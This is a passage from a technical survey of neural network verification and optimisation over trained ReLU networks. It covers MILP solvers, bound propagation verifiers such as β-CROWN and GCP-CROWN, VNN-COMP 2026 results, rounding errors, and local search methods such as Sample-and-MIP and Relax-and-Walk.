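|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet, a customised MILP solver | 2,850 (68%) | 2,418 (46%) | 2,302 (40%) |
| BaBSR, with an LP per subproblem | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| α-CROWN with occasional LPs | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN activation bounds | 336 (3%) | 204 (0%) | 77 (0%) |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 (0%) | 3.0 (0%) | 3.9 (0%) |

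On the Base network, BaBSR averaged about 1,020 subproblems per property, or one every 2.3 seconds. β-CROWN averaged 208,000, or about 1,760 per second. β-CROWN therefore processed subproblems roughly 4,000 times as fast, although the figures come from different groups' experiments.

If a proof required splitting on the same neurons along every branch, each extra neuron would double the number of subproblems, so a 4,000-fold speed-up would let the verifier split on only 12 more neurons in the same time. The fast bound is useful because it is also nearly as tight as the LP's. An equally fast but much looser bound would require more splits, which would soon cancel the gain in speed.

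The table also suggests that the general solver was closer to the specialised verifiers than it first appeared. MIPplanet picks the neurons to split at random. Gurobi, given good activation bounds, timed out no more often than β-CROWN on any of the three networks, although it took longer on average. It needed only 8,500 subproblems on the Base network because its cuts had already tightened the relaxation considerably before branching began.

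The gains are larger on other networks. The smallest fully connected MNIST network tested by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues has five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Their LP-based verifier with single-neuron cuts proved 43 per cent of images robust on this network, while β-CROWN proved 70 per cent, taking an average of 102 seconds per image. Attacks showed that at most 84 per cent could be robust. For small networks like this one, Wang and colleagues still spent 80 per cent of the time budget on MILPs that tightened some of the activation bounds.

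### Adding cuts to bound propagation

Zhang and colleagues noticed that a MILP solver could quickly settle some problems on which specialised verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. The solver's cuts can involve neurons in several layers as well as the binary variables, and bound propagation could not use them. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split. If every true solution satisfies a cut, adding a nonnegative multiple of its slack keeps the bound valid, and gradient steps find a good multiplier.

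The verifier runs CPLEX on the CPU, with branching switched off, to look for cuts while the GPU does the branching. Whenever CPLEX finds new cuts, the GPU uses them to compute its next batch of bounds, so a slow solver never holds up the search. The verifier also starts with the easiest subproblems, which leaves the harder ones until stronger cuts are available.

On the Base network, the cuts reduced the average number of subproblems from 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. On oval21, a harder set of 30 problems from the 2021 verification competition, the best entrants had proved 11, Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds proved 15, and GCP-CROWN proved 23. Attacks succeeded on three of the problems, so at most 27 could be proved.

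How the general solver compares with a specialised verifier depends on the network. The following results show the percentage of 200 CIFAR-10 test images proved robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, for classifiers that mostly had adversarial training. Gurobi, the general solver, had up to 600 seconds per image, and GCP-CROWN, the specialised verifier, had up to 200.

| Network | Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Limit set by attacks |
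|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 27.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 65.0 |

Gurobi does as well as any verifier on the first network but far worse on the other two. On the third network, adding cutting planes helps little, and about a sixth of the images remain undecided.

A MILP solver can become too slow to produce useful cuts for a large network. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), gets its cuts from the verifier's search instead. If the verifier proves that no counterexample has neuron A active and neuron B inactive, then any counterexample must satisfy z_A ≤ z_B, where z is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Unlike an ordinary cut, this inequality may exclude valid inputs, but none that are counterexamples. The cut is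 useful when the proof relied on only a few of the splits made so far, because it then applies to other branches too. BICCOS can handle benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN combines all these methods, and it won the latest International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the rules and results. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The organisers ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, so the maximum total was 2,400.

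| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 46.0% | 14 |

Vibecheck was a new tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. It still solved nearly half the problems, so many of them do not test complete verification.

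The overall percentages also depend heavily on one benchmark. SafeNLP supplies 1,080 of the problems, all on networks with 128 hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. It solved 91 per cent of the rest. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
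| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
| CORA, fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s on average | 180 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network and the transformers are among the smallest. The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and a small enough change leaves few neurons unstable in a network of any size. Difficulty also depends on how the problems were selected. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the proposers removed images that CROWN or a similar method could verify immediately.

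Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100 problems, even though this type of construction makes verification NP-hard in the worst case.

MILP still has a supporting role. α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a MILP solver, along with activation bounds from α-CROWN. Vibecheck uses MILP solving as one of its methods, and Bright, which came seventh, can pass individual subproblems to a solver. Ladner and colleagues conclude overall that bound propagation on GPUs, combined with branch and bound, performs best, as it did in 2025.

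### Rounding errors and wrong answers

The theory behind these verifiers assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Consider a network that computes

ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 1. Mathematically the output is x. In the 32-bit arithmetic common on GPUs, numbers of this size are 8 apart, so adding x changes nothing and the output is always 0. Now suppose the property to verify is that the output stays below 0.5. A verifier using exact arithmetic would report x = 1 as a counterexample, but the network as it actually runs never violates the property. In other networks the error goes the other way, and a verifier certifies a property that the running network violates.

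Trained networks rarely contain constants this extreme, but a score difference very close to zero can change sign for the same reason. Different software may add the same numbers in a different order and get a different result. Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because a property can hold under the exact constraints but fail under the relaxed ones.

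In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers ran it through the network with fixed software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample could not be used to penalise another tool that had claimed a proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software chosen. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

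The penalties in the ranking table include claims of a counterexample made without a valid one, so they do not measure rounding errors alone. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of the errors were numerical. Ordinary bugs can be far more damaging than rounding errors. The last-placed tool, Agate, collected 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

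Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. One benchmark therefore contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 across the benchmark's 60 problems, while SuperSimple's gradient attack found none. But most benchmarks have no known answers, so a false claim of robustness goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "robust" could have scored just as well, so ACT's result is weak evidence that transformers have become easy to verify. The organisers eventually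 aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Where complete verification stops

The clearest evidence on current limits comes from networks trained to be easy to verify. For a new competition benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the networks.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
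|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At 2/255, the wide network is slightly more accurate, but fewer of its images are proved robust. Its true robust accuracy could be from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, and the narrower network's from 66.0 to 72.6 per cent, so even the best verifier's results don't show which is more robust. At 8/255, the verifier settles almost every image, but training a network to withstand such changes reduces its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The competition benchmark deliberately includes many of the slow cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 63 per cent of its 60 problems.

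Networks that were not trained for robustness become too hard to verify at much smaller sizes. In tests by Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN left half the images undecided on an ordinary MNIST network with only 500 hidden neurons.

Deeper networks are also harder to verify. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN to test MNIST networks with five and eight hidden layers. The gap between the percentage of images proved robust and the upper bound set by attacks grew with depth, from 14 to 20 percentage points at a width of 100 and from 13 to 18 at a width of 200.

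Transformers contain softmax and other smooth functions, which bound propagation can enclose between lines but the exact MILP encoding cannot handle. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes each half exactly linear, but the pieces of a smooth function are still curved, so splitting reduces the error without eliminating it after any finite number of splits. The verifier is therefore no longer guaranteed to reach an answer in borderline cases.

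The competition's transformers have two or three layers and reach about 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their designers kept them small and replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification feasible. Although each pixel may change by only 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

Memory is another constraint, since the verifier must store the network's weights and the bounds for a batch of subproblems. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads this data over several GPUs, using techniques from large-model training. This allows larger networks to fit in memory but does not reduce the number of neurons that need splitting.

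Even language models small enough to run on a phone typically have a billion parameters or more, over 10,000 times as many as the competition's transformers. The SafeNLP benchmark shows what verification can currently do for language. One of its two datasets is about recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a small box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

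## Local search with small integer programs and linear programs

Complete verifiers spend most of their time lowering the dual bound. An engineer who wants good plant settings, or a tester who wants an adversarial image, often does not need a dual bound and can just look for better feasible solutions. Local search starts from an input and repeatedly moves to a better one nearby. In a ReLU network it can make large moves, because a linear program (LP) finds the best input in a whole linear region.

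### One linear program per region

A forward pass shows which neurons an input activates. Fixing the binary variables to match turns the integer program into an LP over that input's linear region, with one inequality per hidden neuron. For a classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, the LP can be written with 784 variables and 1,000 inequalities, plus bounds on the pixel values.

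A linear function on a polyhedron reaches its maximum at a corner, so the best input overall is a corner of some region. There are too many regions to solve an LP on each, so the search needs a rule for choosing the next region after each LP.

That choice is difficult because a corner usually lies on the boundaries of several neurons. If k neurons have a pre-activation of exactly 0 at the corner, as many as 2ᵏ regions can meet there. *An Outer-approximation Guided Optimization Approach for Constrained Neural Network Inverse Problems* (Cheon, 2020) proves that an input is a local optimum if and only if it is optimal in every region that contains it, so checking only one or two of the regions is not enough.

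Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier err. Moving from one linear region to the next did not work, because the number of neighbouring regions grows roughly exponentially with the number of boundaries that meet. They instead picked random points around the best adversarial images found so far and solved a small optimisation problem on each point's region, checking at most 1,531 regions per search. On two trained digit classifiers, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, the search found the smallest possible change for all 50 test images, as a MILP solver confirmed. The changes found by a leading gradient-based attack were on average 3 and 7 per cent larger for the two classifiers respectively.

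Sample-and-MIP and Relax-and-Walk handle the neighbouring regions more systematically. Sample-and-MIP searches all the regions that meet at the current corner, while Relax-and-Walk steps into one of them.

### Sample-and-MIP

Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, start with a method that uses only LPs. It draws a random input, solves the LP for that input's region, keeps the best result so far and repeats. Their enhanced version, which later papers call Sample-and-MIP or MILP Walk, adds a local search:

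1. Draw a random input and solve the LP for its region.
2. If the result is not too far below the best value so far, list the neurons whose pre-activation is 0, or very nearly 0, at the corner the LP found.
3. Let the solver choose the binary variables of those neurons, keep all the others fixed, and solve the resulting small MILP. The solution is the best input in any of the regions that meet at the corner.
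4. If the value has improved, repeat from the new corner. Otherwise draw another random input.

In their experiments, a corner's value was "not too far" from the best value if it was lower by less than two-thirds of the best value. If the best value so far is 9, the local search starts only from corners with a value above 3. A stricter limit would save time on MILPs but explore fewer regions.

Each local search that runs to completion ends at a local optimum, because the MILP in step 3 covers every region that contains the current input. Perakis and Tsiourvas also prove that the best value found converges to the true maximum with probability 1 as the number of random inputs grows.

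The convergence result gives no rule for when to stop the search, because the number of random inputs needed depends on the size of a region that nobody knows in advance. The network has finitely many regions, and the one that contains the best input takes up some share p of the domain. The chance that N random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. A 95 per cent chance of hitting the region requires about 3,000 inputs if p is one in a thousand, and about 3 trillion if p is one in a trillion. Local search can help by reaching the best region from inputs outside it.

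Perakis and Tsiourvas also estimate that the method needs about ln(1/δ)/εᵃ samples to come within a small distance ε of the maximum with probability 1 − δ. The exponent a is larger when near-optimal regions are rarer. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a = 3, the formula gives about 3,000 samples. It assumes that the LP results follow a smooth probability distribution near the maximum, which can only be approximately true because a finite number of regions gives a finite number of possible results. A user also has to estimate the exponent a from the regions sampled so far, which may not include the best ones.

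### Sample-and-MIP against four formulations

Perakis and Tsiourvas's main experiment used networks with random weights, one or two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 5 to 1,000 inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1. They gave every method one hour per network. They ran Gurobi 9.5 on a big-M formulation with tightened bounds, on big-M with the subset cuts of Anderson and colleagues, and on the grouped formulations of Tsay and colleagues with two and four groups per neuron.

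With one hidden layer, Sample-and-MIP matched or beat all four formulations at every input size, but never beat the best of them by more than 0.6 per cent. The differences were larger with two layers. The table shows the highest output found for four of the nine input sizes.

| Inputs | LPs only | Sample-and-MIP | Big-M | Big-M with subset cuts | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.292 | None |
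| 100 | 1.463 | 1.846 | 1.769 | 1.735 | None |
| 500 | 3.858 | 5.034 | 4.771 | None | 2.224 |
| 1,000 | 6.179 | 7.495 | 5.971 | 6.086 | 5.182 |

At 1,000 inputs, Sample-and-MIP's result was 23 per cent above Gurobi's best with any formulation. Even the version that only solves LPs at random inputs did slightly better than Gurobi there.

The tighter formulations did worse than big-M here, although they often outperform it when the aim is a proof. In some runs, Gurobi found no feasible solution within the hour.

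In a second set of runs, Perakis and Tsiourvas gave Gurobi a starting solution from 1,000 rounds of the LP-only method. Every run then ended with a solution, but the results did not always improve. With two layers, the big-M formulation's results improved by about 4 per cent on average but worsened at three of the nine input sizes. At 500 inputs, the cuts and both grouped formulations ended at exactly 3.7529, presumably because Gurobi never improved on the solution it was given. Sample-and-MIP reached about 5.0 on the same network.

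### Relax-and-Walk

The MILPs in Sample-and-MIP are smaller than the full problem, but they grow with the network. A corner in a space of 1,000 inputs can lie on the boundaries of hundreds of neurons, each of which adds a binary variable. Tong and colleagues therefore designed Relax-and-Walk to use only LPs. Its local search, which later papers call LP Walk or SimplexWalk, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the current input x⁰ and fix every binary variable to match its activation pattern.
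2. Solve the LP to find x¹, the best input in the region.
3. If x¹ is better than x⁰, compute the direction d = x¹ − x⁰ and move to x¹ + 0.01d, slightly past the boundary. If this would take a coordinate outside its allowed range, leave that coordinate at its value in x¹.
4. Repeat from the new input until the LP brings no further improvement.

Tong and colleagues expect the next region to be better because a network's gradient usually changes little between neighbouring regions. This is plausible in a wide network, since crossing one neuron's boundary only adds or removes that neuron's contribution. If x¹ lies on the edge of the new region, the next LP cannot give a lower output than the one at x¹, even if the small step lowers the output.

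### A walk with two inputs

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 3 that computes

x₁ − 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ + ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 3 ReLU(x₂ − 2)

The output rises with x₁ up to 1 and then falls. It rises with x₂ up to 2, at double the rate from 1 onwards, and then falls. The maximum is therefore 4, at (1, 2). The neurons' boundaries are the lines x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2, which divide the square into six rectangular regions. Starting from (0.5, 0.2), Relax-and-Walk proceeds as follows:

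| Move | Input reached | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.700 |
| LP | (1, 1) | 2.000 |
| Small step | (1.005, 1.008) | 2.011 |
| LP | (1, 2) | 4.000 |
| Small step | (0.99995, 2.00992) | 3.990 |
| LP | (1, 2) | 4.000 |

The last LP returns to the same corner, so the search stops.

Sample-and-MIP also begins with the LP that leads to (1, 1). Two neurons have a pre-activation of 0 there, so the method solves a MILP with two binary variables over the four regions that meet at that corner. The solution is (1, 2). A second MILP over the four regions around (1, 2) finds no better point, which proves that (1, 2) is a local optimum. For this network, Sample-and-MIP needs one LP and two MILPs, while Relax-and-Walk needs three LPs.

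Relax-and-Walk can miss a narrow region. Suppose three more neurons add a spike between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 1.004, with its peak at x₂ = 1.002, where the output at x₁ = 1 is about 5. The first small step lands at x₂ = 1.008, beyond the spike, so the search never solves an LP in a region that contains the peak and still stops at (1, 2). Sample-and-MIP would find the peak, because the regions between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 1.002 touch the corner (1, 1).

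The small step is 1 per cent of the previous move, so its length depends on the starting point. From (0.9, 0.9) the LP moves only 0.1 in each direction, so the small step lands at x₂ = 1.001 and the next LP finds the peak. A much smaller percentage would make skipping a region less likely, but if the step is shorter than the solver's numerical tolerance, the search may stay in the old region and wrongly conclude that it cannot improve. Tong and colleagues chose 1 per cent after preliminary tests in which it was small enough to avoid skipping regions.

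The search can also stop too early at the edge of the domain. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be x₁ + 2x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The maximum is 4, at (1, 1). Starting from (0.2, 0.2), where the neuron is inactive, the LP finds (0, 1), with an output of 2. Continuing in the same direction would make x₁ negative and x₂ greater than 1, so both coordinates stay where they are. The neuron's pre-activation is now 0, but Relax-and-Walk keeps the neuron inactive, as it was when the pre-activation was last nonzero, so it solves the same LP again and stops. Sample-and-MIP would let the solver switch the neuron on and find (1, 1).

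### Starting points from the relaxation

A single walk may end at a poor solution, so the choice of starting points matters. Sample-and-MIP starts from random inputs. Relax-and-Walk solves the linear relaxation of the whole network and starts from the input in the relaxed solution. As in the ISA compression algorithm, this input tends to be promising.

To generate more starting points, Relax-and-Walk forces neurons into the opposite state, one at a time, beginning with the first layer:

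1. Choose a neuron at random, with a preference for those whose relaxed binary variable is far from their true state at the latest relaxed input.
2. If the neuron is active at that input, add the constraint z = 0. If it is inactive, add z = 1.
3. Solve the relaxation again, keeping the constraints added for earlier neurons, and start a walk from the new input.
4. If the relaxation has no solution, the neuron cannot switch while the earlier constraints hold. Remove the new constraint and try another neuron.
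5. After trying every neuron in the layer, go on to the next layer. After the last layer, remove all the added constraints and return to the original relaxed solution.

To apply the preference in step 1, the method adds a small constant to each neuron's distance from its true state and chooses neurons with probability proportional to the sum. With a constant of 0.1, three neurons at distances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 have chances of 58, 33 and 8 per cent. Even a neuron whose relaxed variable is exactly right can be chosen, and the random order gives a different sequence of starting points in each pass through the network.

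The earlier profit example, which maximises ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) − 0.4x₂ on the unit square, shows why forcing helps. The relaxation is highest at (1, 0), where its value is 0.25 but the true profit is 0. A walk from there stops immediately, because no input that leaves the neuron inactive has a positive profit. Since the neuron is inactive at (1, 0), the method then forces it to be active. The relaxation's solution moves to (1, 1), where the profit is 0.1, the true maximum.

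Random starts would find this solution less reliably. The active region covers only an eighth of the square, and from anywhere else the LP leads to a point with x₂ = 0 and a profit of 0. The neuron's pre-activation is below 0 at all such points, so Sample-and-MIP has no binary variable to free and draws another random input.

For constraint learning problems, Cheon suggests starting the search from training examples, such as those whose outcomes are closest to the desired one. The solutions may then stay near the data, where the network's predictions are more likely to be accurate.

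### The random-network benchmark

Tong and colleagues compared Relax-and-Walk with Sample-and-MIP and Gurobi 10.0.1 on the random networks described earlier, with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs and up to three hidden layers of 100 or 500 neurons. They tested five networks for each of the 18 combinations of input size, depth and width, and gave each method one hour per network.

Relax-and-Walk's best solution was at least 1 per cent better than Sample-and-MIP's in 64.4 per cent of cases and at least 1 per cent worse in 12.2 per cent. Against Gurobi, the figures were 55.1 and 12.4 per cent. The results were within 1 per cent of each other in nearly a quarter of the comparisons with Sample-and-MIP and nearly a third of those with Gurobi.

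The advantage over Sample-and-MIP was clearest for layers of 500 neurons with 100 or 1,000 inputs. The number of local searches each method completed within the hour helps explain this. Each cell gives the average for Relax-and-Walk, then for Sample-and-MIP.

| Hidden layers | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 2,882 / 2,562 | 1,038 / 548 | 135 / 100 |
| 1 of 500 neurons | 175 / 165 | 80 / 4.4 | 16 / 1 |
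| 2 of 100 neurons | 429 / 230 | 331 / 40 | 56 / 12 |
| 2 of 500 neurons | 10 / 2.8 | 25 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| 3 of 100 neurons | 422 / 197 | 204 / 18 | 34 / 4.2 |
| 3 of 500 neurons | 11.5 / 2 | 15 / 1 | 3 / 1 |

For one layer of 500 neurons, increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 100 halves the number of searches that Relax-and-Walk completes, but cuts Sample-and-MIP's from 165 to 4.4. The MILPs are tiny with 10 inputs because few neurons' boundaries usually meet at a corner. With 100 inputs, dozens of boundaries can meet, and the solver has to choose values for all those binary variables together. Consecutive MILPs may also search some of the same regions.

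Running more searches does not guarantee a better result. From the same input, Sample-and-MIP's next move is at least as good as Relax-and-Walk's, because its MILP includes the best of the neighbouring regions. Relax-and-Walk's starting points can also be close together, since each new relaxation differs from the last by a single constraint. But when Sample-and-MIP completes only one search in an hour, its result depends heavily on one random input.

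On the largest networks (bottom row), Relax-and-Walk completed only three searches in an hour on ten processor cores, so even LPs were slow to solve at that size.

### When the solver fails

Relax-and-Walk depends on the solver for its first input. Both Relax-and-Walk and Gurobi did badly in the four cases mentioned earlier, where Gurobi could not solve the linear relaxation, but Sample-and-MIP could still start from random inputs. The reported 12.2 per cent corresponds to 11 of the 90 networks, probably including these four. Using a random input whenever the relaxation fails would be an easy remedy.

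Tong and colleagues describe the four relaxations as unbounded. However, a relaxation's true optimum is finite when the inputs are bounded and every big-M constant is finite. The cause must therefore be missing big-M constants or numerical error, so tighter activation bounds might have prevented the problem.

Relax-and-Walk's wins on the wide, deep networks where Gurobi found no feasible solution are weak evidence of how well it searches. One forward pass would have supplied Gurobi with a starting solution, but Tong and colleagues do not report giving it one.

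### Fifty handwritten digits

Tong and colleagues also compared Relax-and-Walk with Gurobi on a trained MNIST classifier, using the 50 images from the earlier discussion of verification. The classifier labels 97.04 per cent of test images correctly. Each method had an hour per image to maximise the score of a likely wrong label minus the score of the right one.

Relax-and-Walk's result was at least 1 per cent better for 68 per cent of the images, and Gurobi's was at least 1 per cent better for 30 per cent. Relax-and-Walk's margins also tended to be wider.

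For a verifier, the five images (10 per cent) for which only Relax-and-Walk found a counterexample matter more than the 68 per cent. If one method raises the score difference to −2.00 and the other only to −2.05, the first is more than 1 per cent better, but neither has found a counterexample. Relax-and-Walk cannot prove robustness, because its only dual bound for the whole problem comes from the initial relaxation, and the rest of the search does not improve that bound.

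### How strong a baseline was Gurobi?

Gurobi 10.0.1, the solver used for comparison, already had techniques for handling ReLU networks. According to Gurobi's release notes, version 10.0 significantly improved performance on MILPs that contain them. Bonami and Achterberg (2023) explain how in *Using Trained Machine Learning Predictors in Gurobi*. The solver receives a matrix of constraints with no indication of which variables form a layer. Neurons in the same layer feed into the same constraints of the next layer, so their columns have nearly identical patterns of nonzero entries. Gurobi 10 groups the columns by these patterns to recover the layers, then tightens the activation bounds with LPs, one layer at a time.

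Perakis and Tsiourvas used version 9.5, which predates these changes, so their comparison is probably less favourable to exact solving than one run today would be. The comparison by Tong and colleagues is also several releases old, and Gurobi reports further improvements on MILPs in version 13.0. Newer versions may also help the local searches, since both use a solver for their LPs or MILPs.

Gurobi's configuration may matter as much as its version. Tong and colleagues tested it on the standard formulation and do not report using externally tightened bounds or grouped inputs. Both changes have greatly increased the number of verification problems that Gurobi can solve. However, that evidence concerns proofs, and in the experiment by Perakis and Tsiourvas the grouped formulations made it harder to find good solutions.

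Most of the evidence for both local searches comes from networks with random weights. Tong and colleagues argue in a later paper that such networks make the results more representative because each one computes a distinct function. But training changes how hard a network is to optimise over, as the earlier results with ℓ₁ penalties show. It can also produce abrupt changes between neighbouring regions, which would make continuing in the same direction less useful for Relax-and-Walk. One digit classifier and 50 images are too few to settle how the methods compare on trained networks.

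The benchmark also covers only one kind of problem. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* points out that Relax-and-Walk maximises a linear function of one network's output over a polytope. Many applications of constraint learning contain several networks, other integer decisions or limits on the predicted values. In those problems, a small step past a boundary could violate a constraint unrelated to the neurons.

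### Where the slower steps are worthwhile

Gurobi found good solutions for the single-layer networks and proved optimality for the smallest of them. Neither local search can prove optimality, so there is little reason to use a heuristic when Gurobi is fast enough to finish.

Sample-and-MIP is competitive when few boundaries meet at each corner. With 10 inputs, its results were similar to Relax-and-Walk's, apart from the four solver failures. Each search it completes ends at a local optimum. Relax-and-Walk is the better choice for wide layers with many inputs, as long as the LPs remain manageable. The same trade-off appears between Relax-and-Walk and the later gradient method, whose steps are faster still. Relax-and-Walk beats that method only on some of the smallest networks.

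### Adding a proof to local search

A local search can become an exact method if a MILP solver checks its result. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool, Sherlock, that does this. Its local search follows the gradient and solves LPs within linear regions, much like the later methods. When the search stalls at an output of u, Sherlock uses the solver to look for an allowed input whose output is at least u + 0.001. If the solver finds one, the local search resumes from there. If the solver proves that none exists, u + 0.001 is a dual bound, so the true maximum is at most 0.001 above u.

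Suppose the local search stalls at 2 in a network whose maximum is 4. Any input with an output of at least 2.001 is enough to restart the search, so the solver need not find the maximum. Every check either raises the best value by at least 0.001 or ends the process, so Sherlock eventually terminates. For a controller with three inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, Sherlock established that the output always lies between about −2.69 and 3.00.

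Sherlock's final check still has to cover the whole domain, which limits the size of network it can handle. With a 20-minute limit, it solved 99 of 100 random networks with 10 inputs and two layers of 10 neurons, in which about half the weights were zero. With five layers of 50 neurons and the same share of zero weights, it solved none.

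## Gradient search and methods that keep the network outside the integer program

Relax-and-Walk needs no integer programs, but it solves a linear program (LP) at every step, which becomes slow on large networks. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks: Going Large with Gradient-Based Algorithms* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the LP with a gradient step, which takes about as much work as running the network forwards and backwards once. The largest networks in the paper have eight layers of 10,000 neurons.

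### The cost of a step

Within a linear region the network computes Tx + t, so its gradient is T. A forward pass finds the active neurons. A backward pass then computes T by starting from the output weights and multiplying by one layer's weight matrix at a time, replacing the entries of inactive neurons with zero. Both passes only multiply a vector by a matrix, so for n₀ inputs and d hidden layers of m neurons, the work grows in proportion to dm² + n₀m.

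A forward pass through a network with 1,000 inputs and eight layers of 10,000 neurons takes about 710 million multiplications. The LP for a single region of that network, written in terms of the inputs, has 1,000 variables and 80,000 inequalities. Computing the coefficients of those inequalities takes about 1,000 times as many multiplications as a forward pass, and this must be done before the simplex method can start. Keeping the neurons as variables avoids that calculation but puts all 710 million weights into the constraint matrix. In the worst case, the number of pivots grows exponentially with the number of inputs, although most LPs need far fewer.

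An LP step achieves more than a gradient step because it moves directly to the best input in the region. A gradient step may cover only a small part of the region, or overshoot it and land somewhere worse.

### Why the gradient does not shrink at an optimum

Projected gradient ascent repeats one update:

x ← P(x + γ∇f(x))

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, γ is the learning rate, and P moves the result to the nearest allowed input. If each coordinate has its own range, P clips it to that range.

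On a smooth function such as −(x − 1)², the gradient shrinks to zero as the search approaches the maximum, so a small gradient is a natural signal to stop. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region. The two-input network used earlier to illustrate Relax-and-Walk has a maximum of 4 at (1, 2). Starting from (0.55, 0.25) with γ = 0.1, gradient ascent reaches (1.05, 2.05) after 13 steps, where the output is 3.90. Later steps cross back and forth over the nearby region boundaries without improving on that output. The gradient's length is 1.41 or 2.24 in the four regions that meet at (1, 2), so it doesn't indicate that the maximum is close. A smaller γ would get closer but take more steps. Conversely, the gradient is zero wherever the network is flat, even if the output there is poor.

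In general, no simple test can replace the gradient's length. Tian and So (2025) prove in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* that checking whether a given point is a local minimum of a piecewise linear function is co-NP-hard, and the same holds for maxima. The difficulty arises at points where many regions meet, which is also where Sample-and-MIP needs a MILP to confirm a local optimum. Tian and So also cite a result showing that no fixed number of steps is a safe stopping rule, because for any number of steps there is a piecewise linear function of two variables on which the gradient method fails to reach even an approximate stationary point in that many steps.

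### PPGA

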